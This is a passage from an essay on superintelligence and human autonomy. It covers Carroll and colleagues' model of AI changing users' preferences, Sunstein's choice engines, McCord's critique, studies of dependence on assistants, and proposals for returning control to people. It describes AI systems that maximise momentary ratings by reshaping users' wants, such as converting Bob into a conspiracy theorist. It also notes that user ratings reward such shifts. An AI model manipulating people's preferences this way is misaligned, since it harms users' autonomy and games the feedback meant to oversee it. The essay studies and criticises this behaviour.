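In their main example, Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round, the AI either shows him some or does nothing. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, and if it stops, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob scores a round 10 without conspiracy theories and −100 with them. Converted Bob scores a round −100 without them and 100 with them. Natural Bob wants the AI to keep conspiracy theories from him even if he comes to believe them, and converted Bob wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing.

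| Over ten rounds, the AI | Natural Bob's total | Converted Bob's total | Total if Bob scores each round as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| never shows conspiracy theories | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| always shows them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will accept one bad round to get nine good ones. Even over three rounds, converting him brings 100 points, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have much the same goal, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Formal deference doesn't help Bob either, because once he has changed, he will ask for conspiracy theories and an AI that follows his wishes will show them to him.

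They also prove a more general result about a person who has two possible sets of wants and can't go back after changing from one to the other. If the average score per round after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that adds up momentary scores over a long enough period will always bring the change about. A superintelligence planning for someone's whole life would be adding up scores over a very long period. But planning over a shorter one doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait scores well now but makes readers distrust later recommendations, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will serve it, even though one that looks further ahead wouldn't.

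### Whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's possible selves should score the AI's behaviour. They test these rules on several cases besides Bob's, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy and hate the life once he had it. The AI can encourage him or leave him alone.

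| The AI tries to maximise | Bob, who starts out in his natural state | Derek, who isn't yet a poet |
|---|---|---|
| the scores he gives at each moment | converts him | leaves him alone |
| the scores he would give at the end | converts him | encourages him until the last step |
| the scores he would have given at the start | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| the scores he would have given if the AI had done nothing | leaves him alone | encourages him |
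| only the next score | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| the scores of one privileged self | depends on the self | depends on the self |
| momentary scores, without altering how his wants develop | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| any scores, provided that no possible self prefers inaction | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to encourage Derek, though they accept that some readers will disagree. Scoring the AI by a person's original wants seems to remove any motive to change those wants, but the AI can satisfy Derek's original ambition only by turning him into a poet who hates poetry. The same rule can trap people. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep him that way and convert him again if he drifts back. Scoring by final wants gives the AI the most freedom to change people, since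 it has to satisfy only the wants they end up with. Carroll and colleagues think this comes close to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them.

The last two rules leave both men alone, but they are too cautious. If the AI may not alter how someone's wants develop, it can't do much as a teacher or a therapist, because changing people is much of the job. The final rule, which is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is meant to allow good influence. A policy passes if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for any self without making it worse for another.

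Bob's case shows how strict this is. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories in *k* of the ten rounds. Natural Bob's total is 10(10 − *k*) − 100*k*, or 100 − 110*k*. If *k* is at least 1, this is lower than the 100 he gives to inaction, so natural Bob vetoes everything except inaction.

Converted Bob doesn't accept this result in any ordinary sense. He gives inaction −1,000, the lowest total he could give anything, and inaction passes only because the rule compares it with itself. If the baseline were instead to show Bob conspiracy theories in every round, converted Bob would veto every other policy, and the AI could do nothing else. In this example, whoever picks the baseline also decides which version of Bob will exist.

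Nearly everyone sides with natural Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudges, but energised Diana is glad of them and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The rule leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, though Carroll and colleagues point out that this might be paternalistic. Since the two cases have the same numbers, no rule that uses only the numbers can treat them differently.

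Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants count. This is true, but a friend who pushes Diana to go for a run has only a rough idea of how she will feel afterwards and can't choose among a thousand versions of the person she could become.

### Inaction as a baseline

The model needs an action that counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues concede is hard to define in practice. In their clickbait example, the system has to recommend something, so they treat ordinary news as the default and call the decision somewhat arbitrary.

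For Bob, an AI that does nothing is the same as no AI at all. The two would be very different for people who already rely on a superintelligence. Suppose a city has used one for ten years to run its clinics, timetables and news. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing from tomorrow, the clinics stop and people's wants change a great deal. If the baseline is a city that never had the AI, someone has to work out what its people would have come to want over those ten years without it. The AI might be the only one able to do this, and the answer would then depend on its judgement.

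As with the null action in general, an AI that foresees who people will become if it does nothing, and does nothing because it likes the result, has chosen who they become. Who someone would have become without the AI's intervention can still serve as a baseline for measuring how far the AI has moved them. But staying at that baseline doesn't show that the AI had no influence on what people want.

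The veto rule also becomes stricter as an AI becomes more powerful. The rule counts every self that the AI could bring about under some policy, so each new way of changing people adds possible objectors. A superintelligence could presumably turn someone into a person who hated being cured of anything. Under the rule, that person's objection would count against a cure, even though the AI didn't intend to create them. A weaker AI that couldn't create such a person would be free to offer the cure.

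Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the model but propose a less rigid rule. They expect that the veto rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit how far a system may move a person's preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them, both at each step and in total over time. The baseline needn't be inaction. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor. They also acknowledge that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline where their preferences come from addiction, discrimination or violence.

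Kanwal and Tran call this a sketch and leave the limits and the baseline open. Their formula also compares *expected* preferences. If a scale from left to right represents political views, a policy with an even chance of turning a moderate into a zealot of either side would pass, because the average of the two zealots is a moderate. Their other conditions include that the person at the end should endorse what happened, but Bob would gladly do that once converted. He is better protected by the condition that the AI must not be likely to add to the factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences, which feeding him false conspiracy theories would violate. That condition doesn't cover moral disagreement, so it might not protect the moderate.

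*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore, based partly on whether the person had deliberated over the information. This seems a better guide than the numbers alone, and would probably distinguish Bob from someone who changed their mind after a year of reading. It works less well when an AI has chosen the reading, as it could for Jeff, the student with the posters.

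Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that serving people's intentions is not enough, because a system can reshape the intentions it serves. In their simulations, advice from truthful, non-coercive AI systems could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They want AI systems to protect human agency as a separate goal, and think the systems will increasingly have to judge whether they are doing so. The system that designs people's choices would then also judge whether those people were still in charge.

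### Sunstein's choice engines

The dispute over AI "choice engines" concerns the same problem in everyday decisions. These systems use what they know about a person to help them choose a car, an insurance policy or a medical treatment. In *Liberal AI* (February 2026), Sunstein argued that engines authorised or required by law could make people better off, while respecting their autonomy, by correcting for missing information and behavioural biases. Because people care about different things, the engines could tailor their advice to each person, and people would remain largely free to choose something else.

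One aim of the engine is to reduce what economists call internalities, the harms that people do to their future selves, as smokers do. To do this, the engine must weigh the person choosing now against a later one, which is a practical form of Carroll and colleagues' question. A smoker's later self would exist, and be ill, even if no engine gave advice, but an engine that advises someone on a career helps shape the later self who judges the advice.

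In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) warned that engines might have biases of their own, including new ones that nobody can anticipate, and that self-interested companies might use the engines to exploit people. *Liberal AI* calls for legal safeguards and holds that illiberal AI already exists.

Sunstein presents John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek as defending free choice with arguments about knowledge. Mill wrote that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own life, while officials have only general presumptions, which may not fit. Hayek argued that markets combine scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. If these are the reasons for leaving people free, an engine that knows someone's medical history and spending better than they do weakens the case for leaving them without its help. The right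 to decline that help still protects people the engine has misjudged.

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) also ties the case for freedom to how well people choose. He argues that on welfare grounds, the case for bans and mandates gets stronger when most people err. When people differ from one another and are informed and unbiased, he thinks it makes sense to leave them alone or at most to "boost" their ability to choose.

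### McCord's reply

In *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, an academy for technologists, answers *Liberal AI*. He starts from Sunstein's own remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic." McCord thinks the romantic side matters more. Mill also wrote that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only in making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. On this reading, choosing is valuable partly because it develops the chooser's powers. A woman who lets a choice engine pick her car may get a better car than she would have found, but she hasn't used her own judgement to compare the options.

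McCord says that Sunstein also uses only half of Hayek's argument. People produce the knowledge that Hayek valued by trying things, bearing the consequences and adjusting, so it doesn't already exist for a machine to collect. If an engine chooses for everybody, people stop doing what produces the knowledge it needs. For example, if a town's residents all eat where the engine sends them, they will stop finding out about restaurants that the engine would never have suggested.

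The Hayek argument seems weaker against a superintelligence than against today's systems, because a good enough predictor could send a few people to the unlikely restaurants and learn from their reactions. It might learn more this way than the residents would have by wandering around. But the residents themselves would learn little about their town, so McCord could still rely on Mill's argument.

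McCord's other main objection applies even if nobody's judgement decays. Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". McCord argues that the engine necessarily decides what counts as a bias, and so defines what the person "really" wants.

An AI can correct some choices without defining what the person wants, but other corrections require it to. Suppose one car costs $20,000 plus $2,000 a year in fuel, and another costs $23,000 plus $1,200 a year. Over five years, the first costs $30,000 and the second $29,000. If a buyer wants the lowest five-year cost and picks the first car, she has made an arithmetic error that the AI can simply correct. But if she says she would rather keep the $3,000 now, the AI has to decide whether this is a reasonable preference or what economists call present bias. Her spending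 records may not show which it is. She might need the money for her mother's rent, or she might regret the choice every year.

Calling the engine's authority "necessary" also overstates the point, since a law could let buyers decide which of their habits count as mistakes. Such a law would protect a buyer who has firm views about her habits, but it would give less protection to one who asks the engine which of them are mistakes.

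McCord expects the two objections to reinforce each other. The better the engine's advice, the more sensible it is to defer to it. The more someone defers, the less practice they get at choosing, and the wider the gap between their judgment and the engine's. Each accepted recommendation also affects what they like, until they want whatever the engine recommends. The superior who signs off a subordinate's proposals loses the motive to check a good adviser, and McCord adds that she would eventually lose the skill as well. Someone in this position can still opt out but may be unable to tell when it would be wise, which would be dangerous if the engine's owners stopped meaning well. People who already deliberate carefully would probably keep the habit while others lost it, so people might become more unequal in their capacity to run their own lives.

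### Whether judgement weakens

The claim about practice is partly testable. McCord cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice problems and 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. A version of ChatGPT that guided students towards answers partly prevented the loss, which suggests that the harm depends on the kind of help.

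Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for the three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5, which would give them the answers if they asked. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. A control group worked without AI throughout. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

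| Task | People in the analysis | Solved without AI: earlier AI users / control group | Skipped: earlier AI users / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a preliminary test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved almost nothing during practice, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking for answers. The second experiment fixed this problem with a preliminary test, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, could be due to chance.

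The losses in the second experiment were concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and the few who ignored the assistant solved 89 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss. The three groups had similar scores on the preliminary test, but those who ignored the assistant did better than the control group, so they may have been more determined to begin with.

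These experiments are good evidence that being given answers for ten or fifteen minutes can leave people slightly worse at a task immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for days or builds up over years. Solving a fraction problem, which has a correct answer, also differs from the ability Mill was concerned with, which is telling what matters. Someone might forget how to subtract fractions and still be an excellent judge of whom to marry.

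Conversations with real assistants come closer to that kind of judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for three kinds of conversation: those that might leave users with false beliefs, those in which users handed over moral judgements, and those in which users handed over actions that ought to express their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and false beliefs were the most common at 0.076 percent. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

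Some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted the answer. Others got complete messages to send to partners and relatives, and appeared to send them word for word. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Most of these figures measure risk. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They found no confirmed cases involving moral judgements. These are probably underestimates, because a case counted only if the user revealed the harm in the same conversation, and someone who has absorbed another's moral standards may never notice. The classifications are also imperfect, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. So the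 study shows that some people hand over judgements about their own lives, but it can't show whether they become worse at making them.

Users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations make Bob's case look less artificial. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values. A user who has changed without noticing rates the conversation well, as converted Bob does, and only a user who still objects rates it badly. An AI that learned from these ratings alone would get little warning when it had changed someone's mind for the worse.

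In the same sample, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but users may have become more willing to confide, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, on 360 prompts designed to tempt the assistant into taking over. Choosing answers by this model's scores had little effect on the problem.

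Sharma and colleagues disagree with McCord about what losing a skill means. They say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost any power over their life. On their account, losing a skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on that judgement. This seems a sensible limit on Mill's argument, which might otherwise count against using calculators. By this test, most of what choice engines would do for car buyers is harmless, but an engine that told people which of their wants to trust would not be.

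An AI can also help in ways that keep people in practice. Liu and colleagues compare current assistants to a mentor who never refuses a request. They want systems that sometimes hold back an answer, as good mentors do, so that people learn to manage without them. But most users in their second experiment had asked for answers. An assistant that gave them hints would be overruling what they wanted that day for the sake of their more capable later selves, who would probably be grateful, as energised Diana is to her trainer.

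## Ways a superintelligence might hand control back

An assistant that gives hints to someone who asked for answers is still deciding how to help them. Other proposals try to take such decisions away from the AI, for instance by having it show people every option or stop forecasting what they will do. The selection test, the wide reading of the dependence test, and the revision test show how far each proposal would succeed.

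### Offering every option

If an AI lists all ten available weekend activities instead of three, the person picks their favourite and the AI has nothing left to select. A complete menu therefore seems to hand control back fully.

Showing people every option works when there are ten, but nobody reads a list of a million to the end, so its order matters. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measures how clicks on Google's search results change when the results are rearranged. Someone who reads only the first hundred entries has, in effect, a menu of a hundred, so showing the full list hardly limits whoever controls the order. Letting people search and sort the list by their own criteria would help a good deal, at least when they know what to look for.

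A complete menu would also include options that it may be wrong to offer. John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* describes a society whose superintelligent machines give adults whatever they ask for, including changes to their own minds, and whose law forbids no peaceful activity. A father warns his son, who is about to come of age, that a person can destroy their own judgement in one rash moment, and that nobody may then force a cure on them.

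Critics of this utopia object that the machines create a danger people would not have met on their own. Someone who had to master neuroscience before altering their own brain would probably be wiser by the time they could do it. So perhaps people should have to do more of the work for more dangerous powers, up to discovering the science themselves. On this view, declining to provide a power doesn't oppress people, just as gravity doesn't oppress them by keeping them on the ground. The critics' opponents reply that being able to rebuild a power is weak evidence that someone is fit to use it, and that changing a brain is easier than repairing a bad change. They add that safeguards don't have to be hidden. In the novel, people can sign a contract that lets a guardian restrain them by force. Windows XP restored the old screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirmed the new one,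 and similar delays could make drastic changes deliberate.

Safeguards like these are for people who make mistakes, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that extra options can harm even people who make none. He rejects the ordinary reasoning, set out in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, that anyone who doesn't want an option can simply leave it. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) combines Dworkin's cases with earlier ones from the economist Thomas Schelling. A night cashier is better off unable to open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten the cashier. A union leader bargains better if the members would never approve a pay cut. Suppose a strike would cost the members 8 percent of a year's pay. If the leader may accept a cut, management can hold out for 5 percent, and the leader should agree because the members would lose more by striking.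 Without permission to accept a cut, the leader might have avoided one altogether.

Velleman's other cases involve no threat. If you invite me to dinner, I can come or refuse, but I lose the option of being absent without refusing, which may have suited me best. A student who is offered extra lessons may lose confidence just from receiving the offer. Velleman's main subject is euthanasia, and he argues that a patient who has the option can no longer be alive by default, and may feel a duty to justify staying alive to relatives who bear the costs. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), a later evaluation of the argument, describes this as a burden of justifying one's existence to one's peers.

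A superintelligence that offered everything to everybody would put a great many people under pressure to justify what they turned down. If people could have a perfect memory, a calmer temper or another century of life by asking, then anyone without them would lack them by choice, and employers and relatives could ask why. Making the offers privately wouldn't help, because everyone would know that everyone else had received them.

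Velleman adds that asking people whether they want an option often does the same harm as offering it. For example, asking whether you would like an invitation is already awkward. So somebody sometimes has to withhold the option without asking, and if the AI does this, it is again deciding which options to withhold from people. Velleman doesn't think such withholding is paternalistic, because the argument assumes that people choose perfectly. He also accepts that a right can outweigh the harm. Patients may refuse treatment because nobody may drug them against their will, even if some would be better off without the choice.

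Philosophers disagree about how much choice is worth having. *Do we have too much choice* attributes to Dworkin and others the view that extra choice stops mattering at about the level that well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have now. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall looks for the best range of options, not just an adequate one, and thinks the conditions for either are stricter than people usually suppose. On both views, someone has to judge which options people should have, and people who are merely given those options, however many there are, cannot revise that judgement.

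### Making people choose

Required choice removes the usual default by making people decide before they can go on. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, found that requiring new employees to decide about a 401(k) plan raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in procedure. After three months, employees' savings looked as they would have after thirty months under opt-in. Evidently, many employees want to enroll but put it off when they don't have to decide.

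Requiring people to choose a search engine had almost no effect on which one they used. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on American desktop users, 2,354 of them according to ProMarket. An earlier version of the paper reports that making Google users pick a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. People picked the engine they knew when asked, but many users whom the researchers switched to Bing by default never switched back, and many of those paid to try it chose to keep using it. Regulators have still relied on choice screens, though Kandula's *Competition by Design* (2026) notes little evidence that they change markets.

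Even where required choice works, the wording of the question can affect what people choose. In a 1993 study, the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case between two divorcing parents. One parent was average in most respects. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Shafir asked some people which parent they would award custody to, and others which parent they would deny it to. If the wording made no difference, the share awarding custody to the second parent and the share denying it should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 119. Shafir's explanation is that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and the second parent had more of both.

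Later attempts to repeat the study have challenged its result. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of these attempts, lists one large project that found a small effect in the opposite direction and another, with 1,026 people, that found no consistent support. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions of the parents were out of date. For example, people now regard "average working hours" as a good thing in a parent, whereas it used to be neutral. With updated descriptions, 71 percent of people asked to award custody chose the parent with more strengths and more weaknesses. Of those asked to deny custody, 57 percent chose the same parent, so only 43 percent effectively awarded that parent custody, a difference of 28 points. The researchers who ran the failed replications answer that most of the classic experiments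 they have repeated still work with the original wording, so age alone is a weak explanation.

If Shafir and Cheek are right, this frame works only when someone has fitted it to what people currently think. That gives people some protection against careless designers, but very little against an AI that knows what each juror currently thinks of each detail.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) is less worried about framing in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He points out that systematic framing effects are hard to find, and that for many choices a large class of equivalent frames gives about the same average result. This seems true of averages, though frames with the same average result can still push individuals in opposite directions. A designer could also ask the question both ways. A juror who picked the same parent when asked whom to award custody and whom to deny it would then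 see that the wording had determined the answer, and could reconsider.

A thousand one-minute decisions would take nearly seventeen hours, so somebody has to pick the few questions that people must answer and set defaults for the rest. Carroll, Choi and colleagues conclude that requiring a choice is best when people procrastinate and differ widely in what they want, and that defaults are better for people who understand little about finance. Requiring a choice makes each result depend on an actual decision, but the AI can still word the questions to get a particular answer, and people who fill in a form don't gain the power to change it.

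### Drawing lots

A cafeteria manager who draws the layout at random isn't choosing what anyone eats. If a pupil would pick carrots under two of six layouts and fries under the other four, a fair draw gives the pupil a one-in-three chance of eating carrots, and nobody intended either result.

Someone still decides which layouts to include in the random draw. If the AI leaves out two of the layouts that favor fries because they are ugly, the chance of carrots rises to one half. The AI can hardly include every layout, since some would hide the allergy labels, and it can set the odds by choosing which ones to exclude.

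Separate draws for each person also leave the totals almost fixed. If a million pupils each have a one-in-three chance of getting carrots, the number who eat them will almost certainly fall within 1,500 of 333,333. The AI therefore gives up control over which children eat carrots but keeps control over how many do. The AI that raised a town's vaccination rate to protect its babies cared only about how many people were vaccinated, so separate draws would leave it in control. One draw for the whole country would make the total uncertain too, but it would also decide everyone's lunch at once.

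Drawing lots passes the dependence test in one respect, because the draw doesn't adjust to cancel what people decide. If the pupil had been someone who always takes carrots, they would have taken carrots. But an undecided pupil has no more control than before, because chance now settles their lunch instead of the AI.

### Declining to predict

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that free government depends partly on lawmakers' ignorance. Where a state can foresee exactly how each possible policy would affect particular people, he wrote, "it is also the state which chooses between the different ends". This is close to premises 3 and 4, applied to governments. Hayek concluded that laws should be general rules, made for such long periods that nobody can know whom they will help, though he knew it sounded odd to praise a system because its designers understood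 less about its effects.

Hayek's legislators couldn't have foreseen much, and Naïve Bill couldn't foresee what his customers would do under layouts he hadn't studied. A superintelligence would have to avoid such knowledge on purpose. People sometimes do this, as when an examiner marks papers without names on them, though she could look the names up. An AI might likewise design people's surroundings in a separate part of itself that has no access to what it knows about each person.

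But the forecasts may be hard to keep out. An AI can't understand a pupil's question about lunch without some idea of what the pupil is thinking, and a good enough idea of that is already a forecast. It also needs to know roughly what a forecast would contain to decide whether to avoid it. An AI that avoids a forecast on those grounds isn't ignorant in the way Hayek had in mind, any more than an official who leaves a letter unopened because he suspects what is in it.

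A less demanding policy is for the AI to forecast in less detail. In *Free to Optimize*, the objector to the $250 gift would accept it from an AI that had predicted the final result less precisely. A hospital AI could estimate how many beds a town will need next winter without working out who will be in them. The AI would still control the totals, much as it would with separate lots.

Suppose the AI does stay ignorant and someone is harmed. A restaurant manager is to blame when a dish with added iron injures a customer with haemochromatosis if the manager could have read the label in two seconds, but not if the manager couldn't have known about the iron. Looking would take a superintelligence almost no effort, so it would have to answer for most of the harm it declined to foresee. But it wouldn't have picked that harm from several outcomes, so chosen ignorance can pass the selection test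 while leaving all the blame with the AI.

Hayek also has a weaker condition. People who write building regulations often know which firms will gain at first, and he tolerates this as long as such effects don't guide them. An AI could meet this condition by disregarding the consequences it foresees, like the manager who leaves the counter alone on principle. But Hayek concedes that the distinction becomes less clear as the predictable effects grow in importance, and a superintelligence could predict nearly all of them. People would also find it very hard to check whether it was disregarding them.

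### Simple rules that stay put

*Free to Optimize* ends with a proposal based on the law. Yudkowsky writes that courts follow precedent to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans, rather than to bring about the best result in each case. He suggests that a very powerful AI could help in a similar way. It would give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own ends, and would not otherwise interfere.

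Such a rule might be that any clinic cures any illness for a day's work. People could then decide for themselves whether to climb mountains or smoke. Hayek compares setting rules of this kind to putting up signposts instead of ordering people which road to take. The rules let people predict what the architect will do, which reverses premise 3, where the architect predicts them. They also pass the wide reading of the dependence test because, like gravity, they don't change in response to what a particular person is going to do.

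If people are left to act within a fixed set of simple rules, someone still has to choose the rules. If the AI foresees the history that each possible set would produce and picks the history it likes, it is still selecting the outcome. Hayek wrote that in a world of perfect foresight "the state could hardly do anything and remain impartial". But the AI can select less when there are few sets to choose from. With 1,000 sets, it can bring about at most 1,000 histories, which is enough to settle about ten yes-or-no questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An AI that can give each of a million pupils either of two cafeteria layouts has 2 to the power of a million combinations to choose from every lunchtime. Limiting the AI to a fixed set of rules therefore removes nearly all of its power to select, provided that it chooses only once. If it rewrites the rules every year, it can settle another ten questions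 each year.

Ten questions may be the ones that matter, though, such as whether anybody has to work or whether people grow old. Hayek says that the content of a rule often matters less than its applying to everyone, as with driving on the left or the right. That fits traffic but not his own list of things no general principle can settle, such as whether to provide more milk for children or better wages for farm workers. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the proposal on similar grounds, wanting fundamental choices and not just choices inside a scheme the AI had thought up.

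Another reader doubted that the rules could be simple. "Nobody dies in an accident" is a simple sentence, but no law of physics resembles it, and applying it would take intelligence. People might then live under an alien mind that merely claimed to follow a rule book. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is whether people can understand the results. Judges' reasoning is far more complicated than physics, he said, yet people predict judges fairly well because people and judges reason in similar ways.

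He also proposed that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month with normal sleep. At 250 words a minute for ten hours a day, that allows about 4.5 million words. A reader mentioned a custom, perhaps Icelandic, of reciting all the laws aloud before each legislative session, which would keep them much shorter. Others objected that short laws are ambiguous, so someone has to interpret them. Hayek similarly complained that statutes requiring whatever is "fair" or "reasonable" leave the real decision to a judge. If the AI is the judge, it regains much of the discretion that the rules took from it.

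The revision test is in tension with the proposal, because people can plan around rules only if the rules last. A town that could rewrite its rules every spring would have more control over them but would find them less useful. Constitutions are a compromise because they can be amended, but only slowly. Rules from an AI could work the same way if people, not the AI, had the power to amend them.

### Letting people design the menus

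A superintelligence could let people arrange their own choices, or choose who arranges them. But someone has to list, order and describe the candidates for that role. If people choose that person too, someone has to arrange that choice as well.

Whether the AI's influence shrinks with each added level of choice depends on whether the same people are easily swayed at every level. Suppose the AI's layouts can change what 30 percent of pupils eat. The school now lets each pupil choose one of two student arrangers, who lay out that pupil's food without the AI. The two arrangers' layouts would lead the same 30 percent to eat different lunches. The AI still introduces the candidates, and its introductions can sway 20 percent of pupils. If being swayed by introductions is unrelated to being swayed by layouts, the AI can change the lunch of only 6 percent. If pupils also choose who introduces the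 candidates, and the AI can again sway 20 percent of them, the figure falls to 1.2 percent. After a few more levels, it is close to zero.

If the same pupils are swayed every time, however, the figure falls to 20 percent and stays there. The extra levels only move the influence on those pupils to an earlier choice, so an AI that knows who they are loses none of it. The AI also saves effort, because one choice of arranger covers years of lunches.

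People's views may also be firmer or weaker when they choose who designs their choices than when they make the choices themselves. The man who gave his partner the key to the candy cabinet was weak in front of the candy but clear about wanting less sugar, so moving the decision up a level solved his problem. But few people have ever compared choice architects. Choosing one might be like choosing a search engine they have never tried, and then a good introduction to an architect would sway them more than a good layout of the original options did.

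Velleman's point about invitations also applies here. People who can design their own menus will be responsible for what is on them. For example, someone who now overeats because of a badly arranged kitchen would be responsible for how it was arranged.

The regress can stop at some point and still be useful. Few citizens have asked who chose the procedure for writing their constitution, but they can still change the constitution. If people can reopen any level when something goes wrong there, an influence that nobody examined lasts only until someone notices its effects. The pupil, for example, can dismiss the arranger or complain that the list of candidates was too short. Self-designed menus therefore do well on the revision test. They are weak against influence whose effects look like the person's own wishes, because then nobody has a reason to reopen anything.

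### Several architects, and tools that ask questions

Koralus argues that people who refuse AI help may be unable to cope with decisions in a complicated world, while people who accept it may end up living by the priorities of whoever frames their choices. He proposes AI agents modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions and then lets them disagree with the tutor's view.

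Koralus gives the example of someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a stopped watch that shows twelve, and it happens to be noon. Your belief that it is noon is true and you had a good reason for it, but most people would say that you don't know it, and so they change their minds about what knowledge is. Koralus argues that the new view is their own, even though somebody else raised the question.

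The aim is what he calls *erotetic equilibrium* (from the Greek for questioning), in which a judgement wouldn't change under any of an appropriate range of questions. For example, a hurried customer of a delivery service orders fish from the nearest good restaurant, and would order the same after long reflection. But if a banner about today's most popular dish makes the customer afraid of missing out, they change the order to something they wouldn't choose on reflection.

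In the notation used for layouts, a person in equilibrium has the same *f* whichever questions they consider. If 20 questions bear on a decision and there is time for three, a tool can raise any of 1,140 sets of three. If someone would give the same answer after any of these sets, an architect can't change that answer by choosing which questions to raise. Being in equilibrium protects people better than limits on the AI do, because it changes *f* itself and people keep it whoever the architect is.

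Until they reach that point, the tool chooses which three questions they hear. Koralus grants that a tutor's own opinions guide the questions, and that a manipulator can ask questions too, so the tool itself has to seek the truth. He accepts that nobody can finally settle which range of questions is appropriate, because any inquiry into this would need limits of its own. He leaves that judgment to communities of inquirers, whose sense of which questions matter improves over time.

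This is a reason to have many such tools. Koralus wants users to own their agents, to keep their conversations private enough to protect freedom of thought, and to choose among agents in a competitive market. With users' consent, the agents would learn from one another. This pooling could help with personalised nudges, which Koralus thinks communities can hardly hold to account because no two people see the same thing. A general warning that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help little. But if members of the passengers' association compared what several agents had told them about the night bus, they might notice that each had heard a different reason for doing without it.

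Rival architects protect people only if their aims differ in the right directions, as with the rival proposers of a budget, and their blind spots differ too. Suppose each of five advisers has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a flaw in a plan. If they err independently, all five miss it about three times in 10,000. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss it about one time in ten. Koralus worries about models that behave alike after training on the same data, mainly because anyone who finds a way to exploit one can exploit them all.

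The market may not favour tutors either. Koralus doubts that people would buy an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked, and takes this as a sign that such nudges make sense only under central control. But an agent that asks awkward questions could also lose customers to one that agrees with them, and the ratings users gave Claude suggest that it would.

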